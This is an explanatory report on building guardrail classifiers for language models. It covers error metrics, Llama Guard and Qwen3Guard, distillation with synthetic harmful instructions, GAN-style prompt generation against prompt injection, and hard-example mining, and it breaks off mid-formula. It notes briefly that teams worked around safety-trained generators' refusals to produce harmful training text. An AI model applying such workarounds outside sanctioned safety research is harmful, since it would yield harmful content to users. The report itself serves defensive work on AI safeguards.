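# Data augmentation and ensembling for LLM guardrail classifiers

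## What does a guardrail classifier do, and how are its errors counted?

A guardrail classifier labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe under a policy, the written rules and risk categories that define what counts as unsafe. Companies run one alongside a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to stop a request for bomb-making instructions, or an answer that contains them, without changing the LLM itself. Guardrail classifiers let some unsafe messages through and block some harmless ones. Researchers have tried to reduce both errors mainly through data augmentation, which adds new or altered examples to the classifier's training set, and ensembling, which combines the outputs of several predictors into one decision.

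### Position, input and output

A guardrail classifier can check the user's prompt before it reaches the LLM, the LLM's response before it reaches the user, or both. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts built to make an LLM break its own rules), also includes guardrails inside the LLM, which inspect its internal states or gradients during processing. In this report, "guardrail classifier" means one that runs outside the LLM and works on text.

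The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes Alibaba's family of guardrail classifiers, reports that labels in public test sets are less consistent for prompts than for responses. The team guesses that some policy writers allow a borderline prompt and trust the LLM to answer it safely, while others prefer to block it.

The input always includes the message, often with the earlier conversation, and in many newer classifiers also the text of the policy. Older moderation tools had a fixed list of categories built in, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as their main weakness because new categories are hard to add. Every classifier outputs at least a label, most can also output a score between 0 and 1, and many name the category of harm. Only three of the 18 guardrail classifiers in *TRACE* (2026)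 produce explanations. The surrounding software handles flagged messages, and may block them, send a stock refusal or pass them to a person. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that anyone deploying such a filter state which messages it covers, which categories are on, the blocking threshold and the fallback, so that others can reproduce its behaviour.

### A language model that writes a verdict

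Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and most of the larger guardrail classifiers since then have been built the same way. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard from Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They fine-tuned Llama 2 (trained it further) on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts with responses, and kept the rest for testing.

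Each input to Llama Guard has four parts: the policy's numbered categories with a plain description of what each one forbids, an instruction to judge either the user or the LLM, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the LLM suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe because it falls under the criminal planning category.

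The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its output. Language models compute a probability for every possible next token before writing one. Because the policy is part of the input, a deployer can replace it without retraining the model, though Meta had to vary the policy text during training to make the model follow it.

Qwen3Guard's generative form broadly follows this plan. It comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. It returns a label (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category and, for responses, whether the LLM refused. "Controversial" marks messages whose status depends on the policy. The Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leaned strict and the other loose, and labeled a message controversial when the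 two disagreed. (The Qwen3Guard report is inconsistent about which mix produces the strict model.) A deployer chooses a strict mode, which counts controversial messages as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, uses small classification layers attached to the language model's last internal layer instead of generating text. These layers label each token of a response as it appears, so the system can cut an answer off halfway. It flags a response only when two tokens in a row look bad, so a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. This version is about two points less accurate on average.

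### A small encoder with a classification layer

The other main form is an encoder, a network that generates no text and is usually much smaller. It processes the whole text at once and turns it into lists of numbers, which a classification layer converts into one raw score per label. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that reads the label names followed by the message and produces a raw score *s* for every label in a single pass. For a choice between safe and unsafe, the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each label's probability is e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over all labels, so raw scores of 2 for unsafe and 0 for safe give a probability of about 0.88 for unsafe. For harm categories, several of which may apply at once, GLiGuard instead converts each raw score separately with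 the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−*s*), and reports every category whose converted score is 0.5 or above.

The main attraction of encoders is their speed. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) timed its own encoders and seven other guardrail classifiers on inputs of 1,024 tokens. The median time was 9 to 34 milliseconds for the encoders and 72 to 309 for the generative classifiers. In the paper's table, the largest Opir model takes 26 milliseconds and the most accurate generative classifier takes 98. That makes the Opir model a bit under four times faster, although the paper claims that every Opir model is at least ten times faster.

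### Counting the errors

The system treats a message as unsafe if the message's score is above a threshold. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 prompts, of which 223 are unsafe. It flags 200, and 160 of those are unsafe.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 160 | 63 | 223 |
| Safe | 40 | 737 | 777 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, here 160 / 200 = 0.80. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags, here 160 / 223 = 0.72. The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that the classifier flags, here 40 / 777 = 5.1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.76. Papers often multiply these figures by 100 and would report this F1 as 76.

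The two kinds of error hurt different people. The 63 misses may let through harmful content, or harmful actions where the LLM can act on its own. The 40 false alarms block legitimate requests, and *UniGuard* (2026) warns that false alarms may unfairly affect users whose language or context differs from the training data.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides much of this. The example classifier scores 89.7%, but one that never flagged anything would still score 77.7%, and its score would be even higher if unsafe messages were rarer. F1 is less misleading because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low when either is low. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested existing moderation tools on real prompts to a chatbot and found two opposite failures. OpenAI's moderation tool of the time had a precision of 84.3 and a recall of 11.7, for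 an F1 of 20.6; it was usually right when it flagged something but missed most toxic prompts. HateBERT, an encoder for abusive language, had a recall of 77.3 and a precision of 6.3, for an F1 of 11.6. Two years later, the largest Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 82.8 on ToxicChat in its loose mode.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe messages are. If only 34 of the 1,000 prompts in the example were unsafe, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would make about 24 correct flags and 50 false ones. Precision would fall from 0.80 to about 0.32, even though the classifier is no worse.

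All these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Two other measures summarise the scores over all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unsafe message scores higher than a random safe one. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. For example, if four messages score 0.9 (unsafe), 0.7 (safe), 0.6 (unsafe) and 0.2 (safe), three of the four unsafe–safe pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. A common way to calculate AUPRC is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each unsafe message, which here gives (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC near the share of unsafe messages in the test. Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class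 and helps a deployer pick a threshold.

A classifier can rank messages well even if its scores are not reliable as probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. The paper's own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well each label would account for the text instead of predicting a label from it. Its error is lower, at 0.0875, but still sizeable. A score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% probability, so a deployer needs labelled messages of their own to set a sensible threshold.

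The two model forms' relative accuracy is less settled than their relative speed. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts for GLiGuard, a small encoder, close to the 89.4 of the best large model in their comparison. Stepanov and Smechov report an average of 69 for GLiGuard on twelve tests of prompts and responses, some of them drawn from the same test sets. Their own largest encoder scored 80, and the best generative classifier scored 81. Both teams averaged the F1 for the unsafe class with the F1 for the safe class. The measured accuracy gap between small encoders and generative classifiers seems to depend a good deal on who chose and ran the tests.

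### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The list of numbers that an encoder produces for a text, called an embedding, is useful even without a classification layer. Training arranges embeddings so that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the position-by-position products of two embeddings *a* and *b*, divided by the product of their lengths: cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same. A program can use cosine similarity to search a store of labelled messages for the ones most like a new message.

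### Why training data is the bottleneck

To isolate the effect of training data, Lin and colleagues trained the same small encoder on different datasets and tested each version on chatbot prompts. The encoder reached an F1 of 42.7 when trained on six older datasets combined, drawn largely from outside chatbot use, and 72.1 when trained on about 5,000 examples from the chatbot itself.

Examples like those are rare because most people do not ask chatbots for harmful content. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts to OpenAI's models and threatening hate in 0.017%. A team would have to read about 250,000 such prompts to collect 100 about self-harm. OpenAI used the classifier it had at the time to choose which messages to label, which raised the share with any undesired content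 from 3.4% to about 40%, but self-harm still made up under 2% of the selected messages.

Someone then has to label the examples. Four researchers labelled ToxicChat themselves because the material was too sensitive for crowd workers, and they called the process "highly costly". Only 7.1% of the 10,166 messages were toxic. The examples are also unevenly spread across categories. Llama Guard's data, labelled by an in-house team of expert testers, has 3,915 prompts on criminal planning but only 89 on suicide and self-harm, and a quarter of those 89 went to the test set. Qwen3Guard's training set is far larger, at 1.19 million samples, but the Qwen Team relied heavily on language models to write and label it. Even so, Qwen3Guard remained weak on copyright violations, which are rare.

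More data of the same kind would not settle the cases near a policy's boundary. Markov and colleagues call the boundaries between their categories inherently subjective, and Stepanov and Smechov list quoted hate speech and lessons about dangerous topics among the disputed cases. The scores of Qwen3Guard's two modes give an idea of how much these cases matter. On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive test set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each test set. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older model. Llama Guard's results showed the same problem in 2023. Its AUPRC was 0.945 against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation tool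 on Meta's own test set, but 0.847 against 0.856 on OpenAI's.

One remedy is to add training examples of rare categories and borderline cases. A language model can write these examples, or developers can find them by searching through the classifier's mistakes. The other remedy is to combine the classifier's score with predictions from a second classifier or from the labels of stored messages whose embeddings are closest to the new message's.

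## How do language models write extra training examples?

The quickest way to fill a gap in a training set is to have a language model write the missing messages. Either a second model labels them, or the developer picks a label first and asks for text to match. Language models with safety training often refuse to write harmful text, and several teams had to work around this.

Most work on generating training examples with language models aims to cover more topics and more ways of phrasing them, and leaves deliberately hard examples to other methods. Its weaknesses are wrong labels, repetitive text and text that doesn't closely resemble real traffic.

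### Learning from a larger classifier

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted a guardrail classifier small enough to run on a phone. They used knowledge distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The teacher was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter successor to Llama Guard, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters. The starting data came from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and responses labeled safe or unsafe.

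For each training example, the student tries to minimise this loss:

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + λ · BCE(*c*, *q*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability that the example is unsafe, *q* is the student's, and *c* is the label in the dataset, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). It is zero when *p* and *q* are equal and grows as they move further apart. The second term, binary cross-entropy, compares the student's prediction with the dataset label. It equals −ln *q* if the label is unsafe and −ln(1 − *q*) if the label is safe. (The paper prints this term without its minus sign, which must be a slip because it would reward wrong answers.) The weight λ, which the team set to 0.5, controls the balance between the two terms.

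Suppose the teacher gives an unsafe example a score of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6. The first term is 0.23, the second is 0.51, and the loss is 0.37. If the student raises its score to 0.9, the first term falls to 0, the second to 0.11, and the loss to 0.05.

Training worked best when the team rounded the teacher's probability to 0 or 1 before computing the loss. The first term then becomes the cross-entropy against the teacher's label, so an original example has two equally weighted labels, one from the dataset and one from the teacher. A synthetic example has only the teacher's label, so both terms of the loss train the model toward it.

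To make the synthetic examples, the team showed a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, a few random examples from the training set and had it write a new harmful instruction. They collected 100,000 of these. One language model then wrote a refusal to each instruction, and another wrote a response that complied. The team also kept a copy of each instruction with no response. The teacher scored all three versions, and the team labeled any version that scored above 0.5 "unsafe". This scoring identifies some of the cases where the generator wrote a harmless instruction instead of a harmful one. For example, one published sample asks for a story about the moral implications of AI-generated avatars, and it counts as safe because the teacher scored it 0.002.

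The team compared this with two other augmentation methods. EDA copies existing examples and randomly inserts, swaps or deletes words, or replaces them with synonyms. The GFlowNet method trains a small language model to write prompts that read naturally and that the teacher rates as harmful. The scores are averages over four test sets and three training runs.

| Student's training data | F1 | AUPRC |
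|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix only | 72.7 | 0.796 |
| plus EDA copies | 71.3 | 0.816 |
| plus GFlowNet prompts | 72.8 | 0.805 |
| plus Gemma's instructions, with responses | 73.6 | 0.836 |

The AUPRC gain of 0.040 is much larger than the spread between runs, about 0.006, while the F1 gain of 0.8 points is roughly the size of that spread. So the synthetic examples clearly improved how the student ranks messages, but did little to improve its decisions at the threshold the team used.

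The gain also varies widely across test sets. AUPRC rose by 0.092 on OpenAI's moderation test set and by 0.072 on ToxicChat. It barely changed on HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests with responses, and fell slightly on WildGuardMix's test split. Better coverage should produce this pattern, since the student had already learned the style of WildGuardMix.

Some of the gain may come from practice at judging prompts alone rather than from new subject matter. OpenAI's set and ToxicChat contain prompts without responses. When Lee and colleagues left out the copies with no response, the average AUPRC fell to 0.763, below the score with no synthetic data.

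The average AUPRC also depended on the generator, and was between 0.812 and 0.822 when five other language models replaced Gemma. The paper claims that every generator beats the other augmentation methods on average, but EDA's 0.816 is above the lowest of these scores and close to the rest. Most of the generators therefore improved very little on EDA, which makes random word edits and needs no language model.

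### When the labels are wrong

ToxicChat is a useful test of whether a student copies its teacher's mistakes, because the teacher, Llama Guard 3, performs poorly on it, with an AUPRC of 0.48. The student reached 0.68 without synthetic examples and 0.76 with them. It probably beat the teacher even without synthetic examples because half of its loss came from the dataset's own labels. But the synthetic examples improved the score further, even though only the teacher had labelled them. Perhaps the teacher is less accurate on the ambiguous prompts of real users than on blunt synthetic ones. Most of the published synthetic samples score above 0.9.

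A teacher can also be more reliable than the labels it replaces. In *Protect* (2025), a set of guardrail classifiers for businesses, the teacher changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly on items wrongly marked as violations. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* likewise credits distillation with filtering out noisy annotations. However, a disagreement rate doesn't establish which label was right. The pipeline in *DT-Guard* (2026) is more careful. It keeps an example if the model's label matches the original, and sends disputed cases through several rounds of voting and expert checks.

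The test set needs labels from a source other than the teacher. If the teacher labelled it too, a student that copied all of the teacher's errors would get a perfect score. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) never runs the teacher over its benchmark because the scores would then measure only agreement with the teacher.

When the developer picks the label first, the language model may fail to write a message that fits it. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) checks for this with a debate between copies of a language model. One copy, the advocate, always argues for the intended label. Two others, the judges, read the message and the advocate's case and give their own labels over at most two rounds. The example enters the training set only if both judges end up choosing the intended label. Otherwise, the generator rewrites the message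 using their objections, and the system drops the example after a fixed number of failures.

One of their examples is a question and answer about how vaccine adjuvants work, with the intended label "no health advice". One judge first calls it health advice, then switches in the second round because the answer doesn't recommend anything. In one task, more than 30% of the debates involved a conflict like this, either between the judges or with the intended label.

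On a test set with human labels, a classifier trained on debated examples got 85% right, against 58% for one trained on unchecked examples. A third classifier, trained on examples written, criticised and revised by a single model, got 53%. Mazza and Levi think a model on its own tends to reinforce its first judgment. They don't say which of their four tasks these figures come from. They asked for borderline messages, where a wrong label is most likely, so debate would presumably help less with plainer examples.

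The same paper gives some evidence that a classifier need not inherit the errors of the model that wrote its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote, defended and judged all the training examples. On the health advice task, it labels 73% of the human test set correctly, while a smaller OpenAI model fine-tuned on its examples gets 89%. The two are about level on the other three tasks. A model can evidently produce training data that is better than the labels it gives when classifying directly, at least if the data is checked first.

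### Getting more varied text

A language model tends to repeat a few phrasings when asked for the same thing many times. Lee and colleagues saw diminishing gains as they went from 20,000 to 100,000 synthetic examples, and they suspect redundancy because their generator wrote each instruction independently of the others. They do report that the training prompts formed 65 clusters before augmentation and 332 after, but the training set had also grown a great deal, and a bigger set may well form more clusters anyway.

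*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that variety matters. The researchers trained 112 detectors for four faults in LLM responses: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source text. In each run, they replaced the real faulty responses with synthetic ones, then tested the detector on real responses. Pushing the generator harder towards a fault generally made its text less varied. The strength of the fault was a poor guide to the data's value, since responses that showed sycophancy or unfaithfulness more strongly produced worse detectors. A combined score for strength, coherence and diversity correlated positively with AUROC for all four faults. The correlations never exceeded 0.49, and each rests on only 28 runs, so diversity is one useful signal among several.

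In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) at Capital One, an American bank, try to control variety directly with a two-stage method.

The first stage places new examples near chosen points in the space of embeddings. The team converts an existing harmful text into a target vector *t* by adding up the embeddings of its tokens. They then fine-tune a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to take this vector as input along with a short prompt that names the harm category, and to write a matching text. The loss for this training is

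loss = cross-entropy + α · Σ *w*ᵢ ‖*t* − *e*ᵢ‖

The cross-entropy is the usual penalty for failing to predict the original text. In the second term, *e*ᵢ is the embedding of the *i*-th output token and ‖*t* − *e*ᵢ‖ is its distance from the target. The weight *w*ᵢ is e^(−distance) for that token divided by the sum of e^(−distance) over all tokens, so the nearest tokens count most. If an output had two tokens, at distances 1 and 3, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12 and the penalty would be 1.24, whereas a plain average would give 2. The model therefore only has to bring some part of the text close to the target. When the team used the average embedding of the output instead, the model wrote very short texts. They set α to 3 after trying six values.

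After training, the model reconstructs the text of an existing example from its vector and category. The reconstruction is only approximate, because a sum of embeddings loses word order and other detail. The result is a variant with a similar vector and, in principle, the same category. Oddly, the loss compares a sum over a whole text with single tokens, so for long texts every token may be far from the target. The paper doesn't examine this.

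The second stage, which the team calls multi-agent reflection, moves examples away from the originals. A language model writes four new versions of each text, changing things like the tone, length, wording or grammar. Each version then has to pass three checks:

- Its embedding must have a cosine similarity to the original's of no more than 0.85.
- A language model in the role of evaluator must be confident, with a score of at least 90 out of 100, that the original category still applies.
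- The evaluator must be equally confident that the rewrite made at least one of the requested changes.

If a version fails, the generator receives the reasons for the failure and instructions for another attempt, up to five times. Most versions that eventually pass do so in the first round. The first two checks are meant to oppose each other, because the text should change a lot while keeping the same label.

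The team tested both stages on BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions and answers, and on WildGuard, the collection that HarmAug also used. They grouped the original labels into four categories: illegal activities, violence and harmful behaviour, insulting or toxic language, and controversial topics. They started with 600 examples per category, added another 600 per category from the first stage, and then added 1,200 examples from the second. With each version of the training set they fine-tuned two encoders, ModernBERT and RoBERTa. As a control, they also replaced the second stage's output with the same number of raw rewrites, without filtering out those that failed the checks. These are the average F1 scores:

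| Test set and encoder | Original data | Plus first stage | Plus both stages | Plus first stage and unfiltered rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 57 | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 63 | 70 | 73 | 70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 68 | 73 | 77 | 76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 65 | 73 | 77 | 73 |

The first stage adds 7.5 points on average and the second adds another 3. In the control column, unfiltered rewrites added nothing on average to the first stage's score, so the second stage's gain seems to come from the checks and not from the extra data. This worked even though the same language model was both writer and evaluator, while self-criticism did badly in the *BARRED* experiment. The separate embedding check may have helped.

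The first stage has no such control. It doubled the training set, so it is unclear how much of the 7.5-point gain would have come from adding any other 600 examples per category. On WildGuard, ModernBERT's F1 for controversial topics fell from 76 to 71 after the first stage and to 70 after the second, although the paper claims improvement on all metrics.

A bigger limitation for guardrail classifiers is that the test apparently contains no safe messages, since the overall F1 mostly equals the mean of the scores for the four harm categories. If so, Rad and colleagues measured how well a classifier sorts harmful texts into types, which is useful, but they did not measure whether the added data would cause more false alarms.

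Other teams plan for variety before generating examples. Mazza and Levi ask a language model to list the dimensions along which messages for a given policy can differ, then to propose many values for each one. The generator gets a randomly chosen value for every new example. For a rule about users who repeat themselves, one value was replacing a word with its opposite, which makes two nearly identical messages mean different things. Accuracy rose as they used more values, quickly at first and then slowly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) works through every subcategory of a written policy and ends up with about 1.26 million examples, only 35% of them harmful.

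Developers can also vary the language model that writes the examples or the persona it writes as. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 open language models as generators. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) reports that giving a generator invented user personas made its harmful comments more varied, whichever language model wrote them. Those comments were generated for testing, so it is unclear whether a classifier would learn more from them than from less varied ones.

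### Making synthetic text resemble real messages

Varied text with correct labels can still differ from what users type. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) addresses this problem for two applications at the bank JPMorgan Chase. One is a search engine for financial reports, which needed protection from prompt injection (text that tries to override an LLM's instructions). The other is a chatbot that should answer questions about a cash management product and refuse to discuss anything else. Both applications had plenty of harmless queries from real users but hardly any unsafe ones.

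The method's structure comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and a second learns to spot them. This version changes only the wording of a prompt and leaves the networks unchanged.

1. The generator, an LLM, receives some real harmless queries and a description of what the policy forbids. It writes unsafe messages, either from scratch or by altering the real queries.
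2. The discriminator, a separate LLM, sees one real and one synthetic message. It has to pick out the synthetic one and explain its choice.
3. The system collects these explanations and summarises them in two lists, one of features that gave the synthetic messages away and one of features that fooled the discriminator.
4. The optimizer rewrites the generator's prompt to get fewer of the first kind and more of the second.

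The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or when the optimizer finds nothing worth changing.

At first the team let the discriminator's instructions evolve too. After one revision, the instructions were to look for harmful content instead of unnatural language. This was an easy shortcut for telling synthetic messages from real ones, because all the synthetic messages were unsafe and all the real ones were safe. The team then kept the instructions fixed.

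A classifier trained on this data could learn to recognise synthetic text instead of policy violations. It would then do very well on validation data with the same mix but badly on real unsafe messages. This risk is a good reason to make synthetic messages realistic and to trust only tests on real data. Lakara and colleagues used test sets with no synthetic messages. To compare the full loop with a single pass through the generator, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter language model on the data from each. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for unsafe messages and the F1 for safe ones.

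| Test | Single pass | Full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, macro F1 | 86 | 92 |
| Prompt injection, accuracy | 92% | 95% |
| Off-topic queries, macro F1 | 45 | 66 |
| Off-topic queries, accuracy | 73% | 76% |

The off-topic test set has 154 safe queries and only 46 unsafe ones, so a handful of messages could move the score by several points. A classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 77% and a macro F1 of about 43. The single-pass version does hardly better, which would be consistent with it having learned to spot synthetic text, though there could be other causes. The full loop's version does catch real off-topic queries, but its accuracy is still no better than if it flagged nothing. The prompt injection result is more reliable because that test set has 114 unsafe queries out of 581. Both classifiers from the full loop also beat GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI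 model, working from a written prompt.

The team warns that two internal applications are a narrow test and that the generated data may miss the complexity of real input. Synthetic test sets would have hidden this second problem. In Mazza and Levi's experiments, the smaller fine-tuned OpenAI model scored 99% on synthetic health questions but 89% on the human test set. On a rule about employees' privacy, it scored 98% and 87%. People had verified the labels of the synthetic tests, so the gap comes from the messages themselves. On the rule about repetition, the human test set was slightly easier.

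Results on ToxicChat's real user prompts are mixed. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that augmentation with paraphrases had only a limited impact on ToxicChat results. HarmAug's student model improved, but reached an F1 of only 62.8 after training on WildGuardMix and 100,000 synthetic instructions. Lin and colleagues reached 72.1 with about 5,000 real examples. These two studies used different training setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a team with access to real traffic should label a few thousand messages from it before generating a much larger synthetic set.

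## How are harder examples found or made, and does training on them help?

A classifier soon has little more to learn from most examples in a large training set, whether real or synthetic. Under the cross-entropy loss, an unsafe message that the classifier scores at 0.99 adds a loss of only 0.01, while one scored at 0.4 adds 0.92. Hard examples, which the classifier gets wrong or judges inconsistently, should therefore be more useful than ordinary ones. Developers can look for them in data they already have or use a language model to write new ones.

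Training on harder examples usually raises F1 by less than one point in studies that measured its effect separately. It is also hard to tell how much of any gain comes from the examples' difficulty, because adding hard examples usually means more data or more training. Training a second classifier with the same number of extra ordinary examples could separate these effects, but most of the studies below did not do this.

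### Judging the same prompt several times

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (*Safety Through Reasoning*, 2025) looked for hard examples in the WildGuardMix training set. Their guardrail classifier is a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label. To train it, they gave DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model, each example with its correct label and had it write the reasoning. The classifier's answers involve some randomness, so it can give the same prompt different labels on different runs.

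The team ran the trained classifier four times on each prompt, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They counted a prompt as hard if two or three of the four answers were right. They then added extra copies of the hard prompts to the training set and trained the classifier for a second round.

Average F1 on the safety test sets rose from 84.1 to 84.8. Most of the gain was on responses, where F1 rose from 83.6 to 84.6, while prompts gained 0.3 points. On two test sets with policies that the classifier had not seen in training, F1 fell from 87.8 to 87.5. The gain on the safety tests could be due to chance variation between training runs. When the team trained four classifiers on different random samples of 5,000 examples, the classifiers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

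The gain more plausibly came from extra training than from extra data, since the copies contain nothing new and a classifier trained on 5,000 random examples already did as well as one trained on the full set. In other experiments, classifiers trained on only 500 examples averaged about 75 after the usual five passes through the data, and one reached 82.8 after 50 passes. Extra passes would help much less with a full training set, but the gain to explain is also small. The team did not run a second round with extra copies of random prompts, which would have tested this explanation. They also got about the same gain with no special treatment of hard prompts, by training a classifier to answer both with and without written reasoning. It scored 84.6 and 84.7 in its two modes.

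Sreedhar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the hard prompts. They used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depended on whether the label was right. The best run gained 1 point on one set of responses, lost 1 to 2 points on every other task, and ended 1.1 points lower on average. Perhaps the classifier needs the written reasoning that supervised training provides to learn from hard prompts, because a reward for the right label carries very little information about why a borderline prompt has that label.

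### Hard or mislabelled?

The team's definition of a hard prompt excludes prompts that the classifier got right once or never, because they wanted to separate difficult prompts from mislabeled ones. If a prompt's label is wrong, a classifier that understands the prompt well will be marked wrong nearly every time.

A made-up example shows how well the rule can work. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are easy, 60 are hard and 40 have the wrong label. The classifier's answer matches the recorded label 99% of the time on the easy prompts, 60% of the time on the hard ones and 5% of the time on the mislabelled ones. After four independent answers to each prompt, the expected counts are:

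| Answers that match the label | Easy | Hard | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 865 | 8 | 0 |
| Two or three | 35 | 41 | 1 |
| None or one | 0 | 11 | 39 |

About four fifths of the prompts in the bottom row are mislabelled, but hardly any in the middle row are. Training on the bottom row would mostly teach the classifier to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

The rule can remove useful examples when a classifier has a blind spot, because the classifier then makes the same error every time on correctly labeled prompts. For example, *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, which missed 58 of 133 unsafe messages from Taiwan. About 69% of the misses had the same format, a rhetorical question in the style of local internet gossip. Discarding every prompt that Llama Guard 3 consistently got wrong would probably remove the examples most useful for training it. A consistent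 error can come from either a blind spot or a wrong label, so someone has to read at least a sample of these prompts to tell which.

Sorting examples by their loss takes less compute, since it needs only one score for each. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, from Apple, first trains a small classifier and computes its loss on every training example. It discards the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors, using 20% as a rule of thumb. From the rest, it keeps the examples whose loss is above the dataset's average, which it calls "hard but learnable".

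A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that training on some high-loss examples hurts performance. The team changed the training loss so that anomalous examples formed a distinct high-loss group, deleted that group and trained again. F1 rose on all four test sets, for example from 49 to 59 on ToxicChat and from 83 to 87 on WildGuardMix's test split. However, AUPRC fell by about 0.01 on ToxicChat and on OpenAI's test set, so deleting the group improved decisions at the threshold more reliably than it improved the ranking of messages.

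### Learning to prefer the right answer

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes fuller use of repeated answers by pairing a right answer with a wrong answer to the same prompt and training the classifier to prefer the right one. This is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on comparisons.

Their classifier, GuardReasoner, also writes out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for about 127,000 training examples, which came from WildGuardMix and three other public datasets. After ordinary training on these, the preference stage has four steps:

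1. The classifier answers each training prompt several times.
2. Three more classifiers do the same. Each of them learned from WildGuardMix and two of the other three datasets, so they tend to stumble on different prompts.
3. The team keeps the prompts that produced both right and wrong answers.
4. For each of these prompts, they pick one right and one wrong answer at random, with the reasoning included.

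This gave 23,000 pairs for the smallest version of the classifier, which has 1 billion parameters, and about 15,000 for each of the larger ones. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −α · ln σ(*A* − *B*)

where *A* = β · ln(*P*(right) / *P*₀(right)) and *B* = β · ln(*P*(wrong) / *P*₀(wrong)). *P* is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the whole answer, and *P*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives to it. σ is the sigmoid function, and the team set β to 0.01. The loss falls as the classifier makes the right answer more likely, and the wrong one less likely, than they were at the start.

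When training starts, *P* equals *P*₀, so *A* and *B* are both 0 and the loss before weighting is −ln σ(0), or 0.69. GuardReasoner's answers are about 250 tokens long. If training makes each token of the right answer 10% more likely and each token of the wrong answer 10% less likely, *A* becomes 0.01 × 250 × ln 1.1, or 0.24, and *B* becomes −0.26. *A* − *B* is then 0.50, and the loss before weighting falls to 0.47.

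The weight α makes harder prompts count more:

α = 1 + Norm(number of wrong answers − number of right answers)

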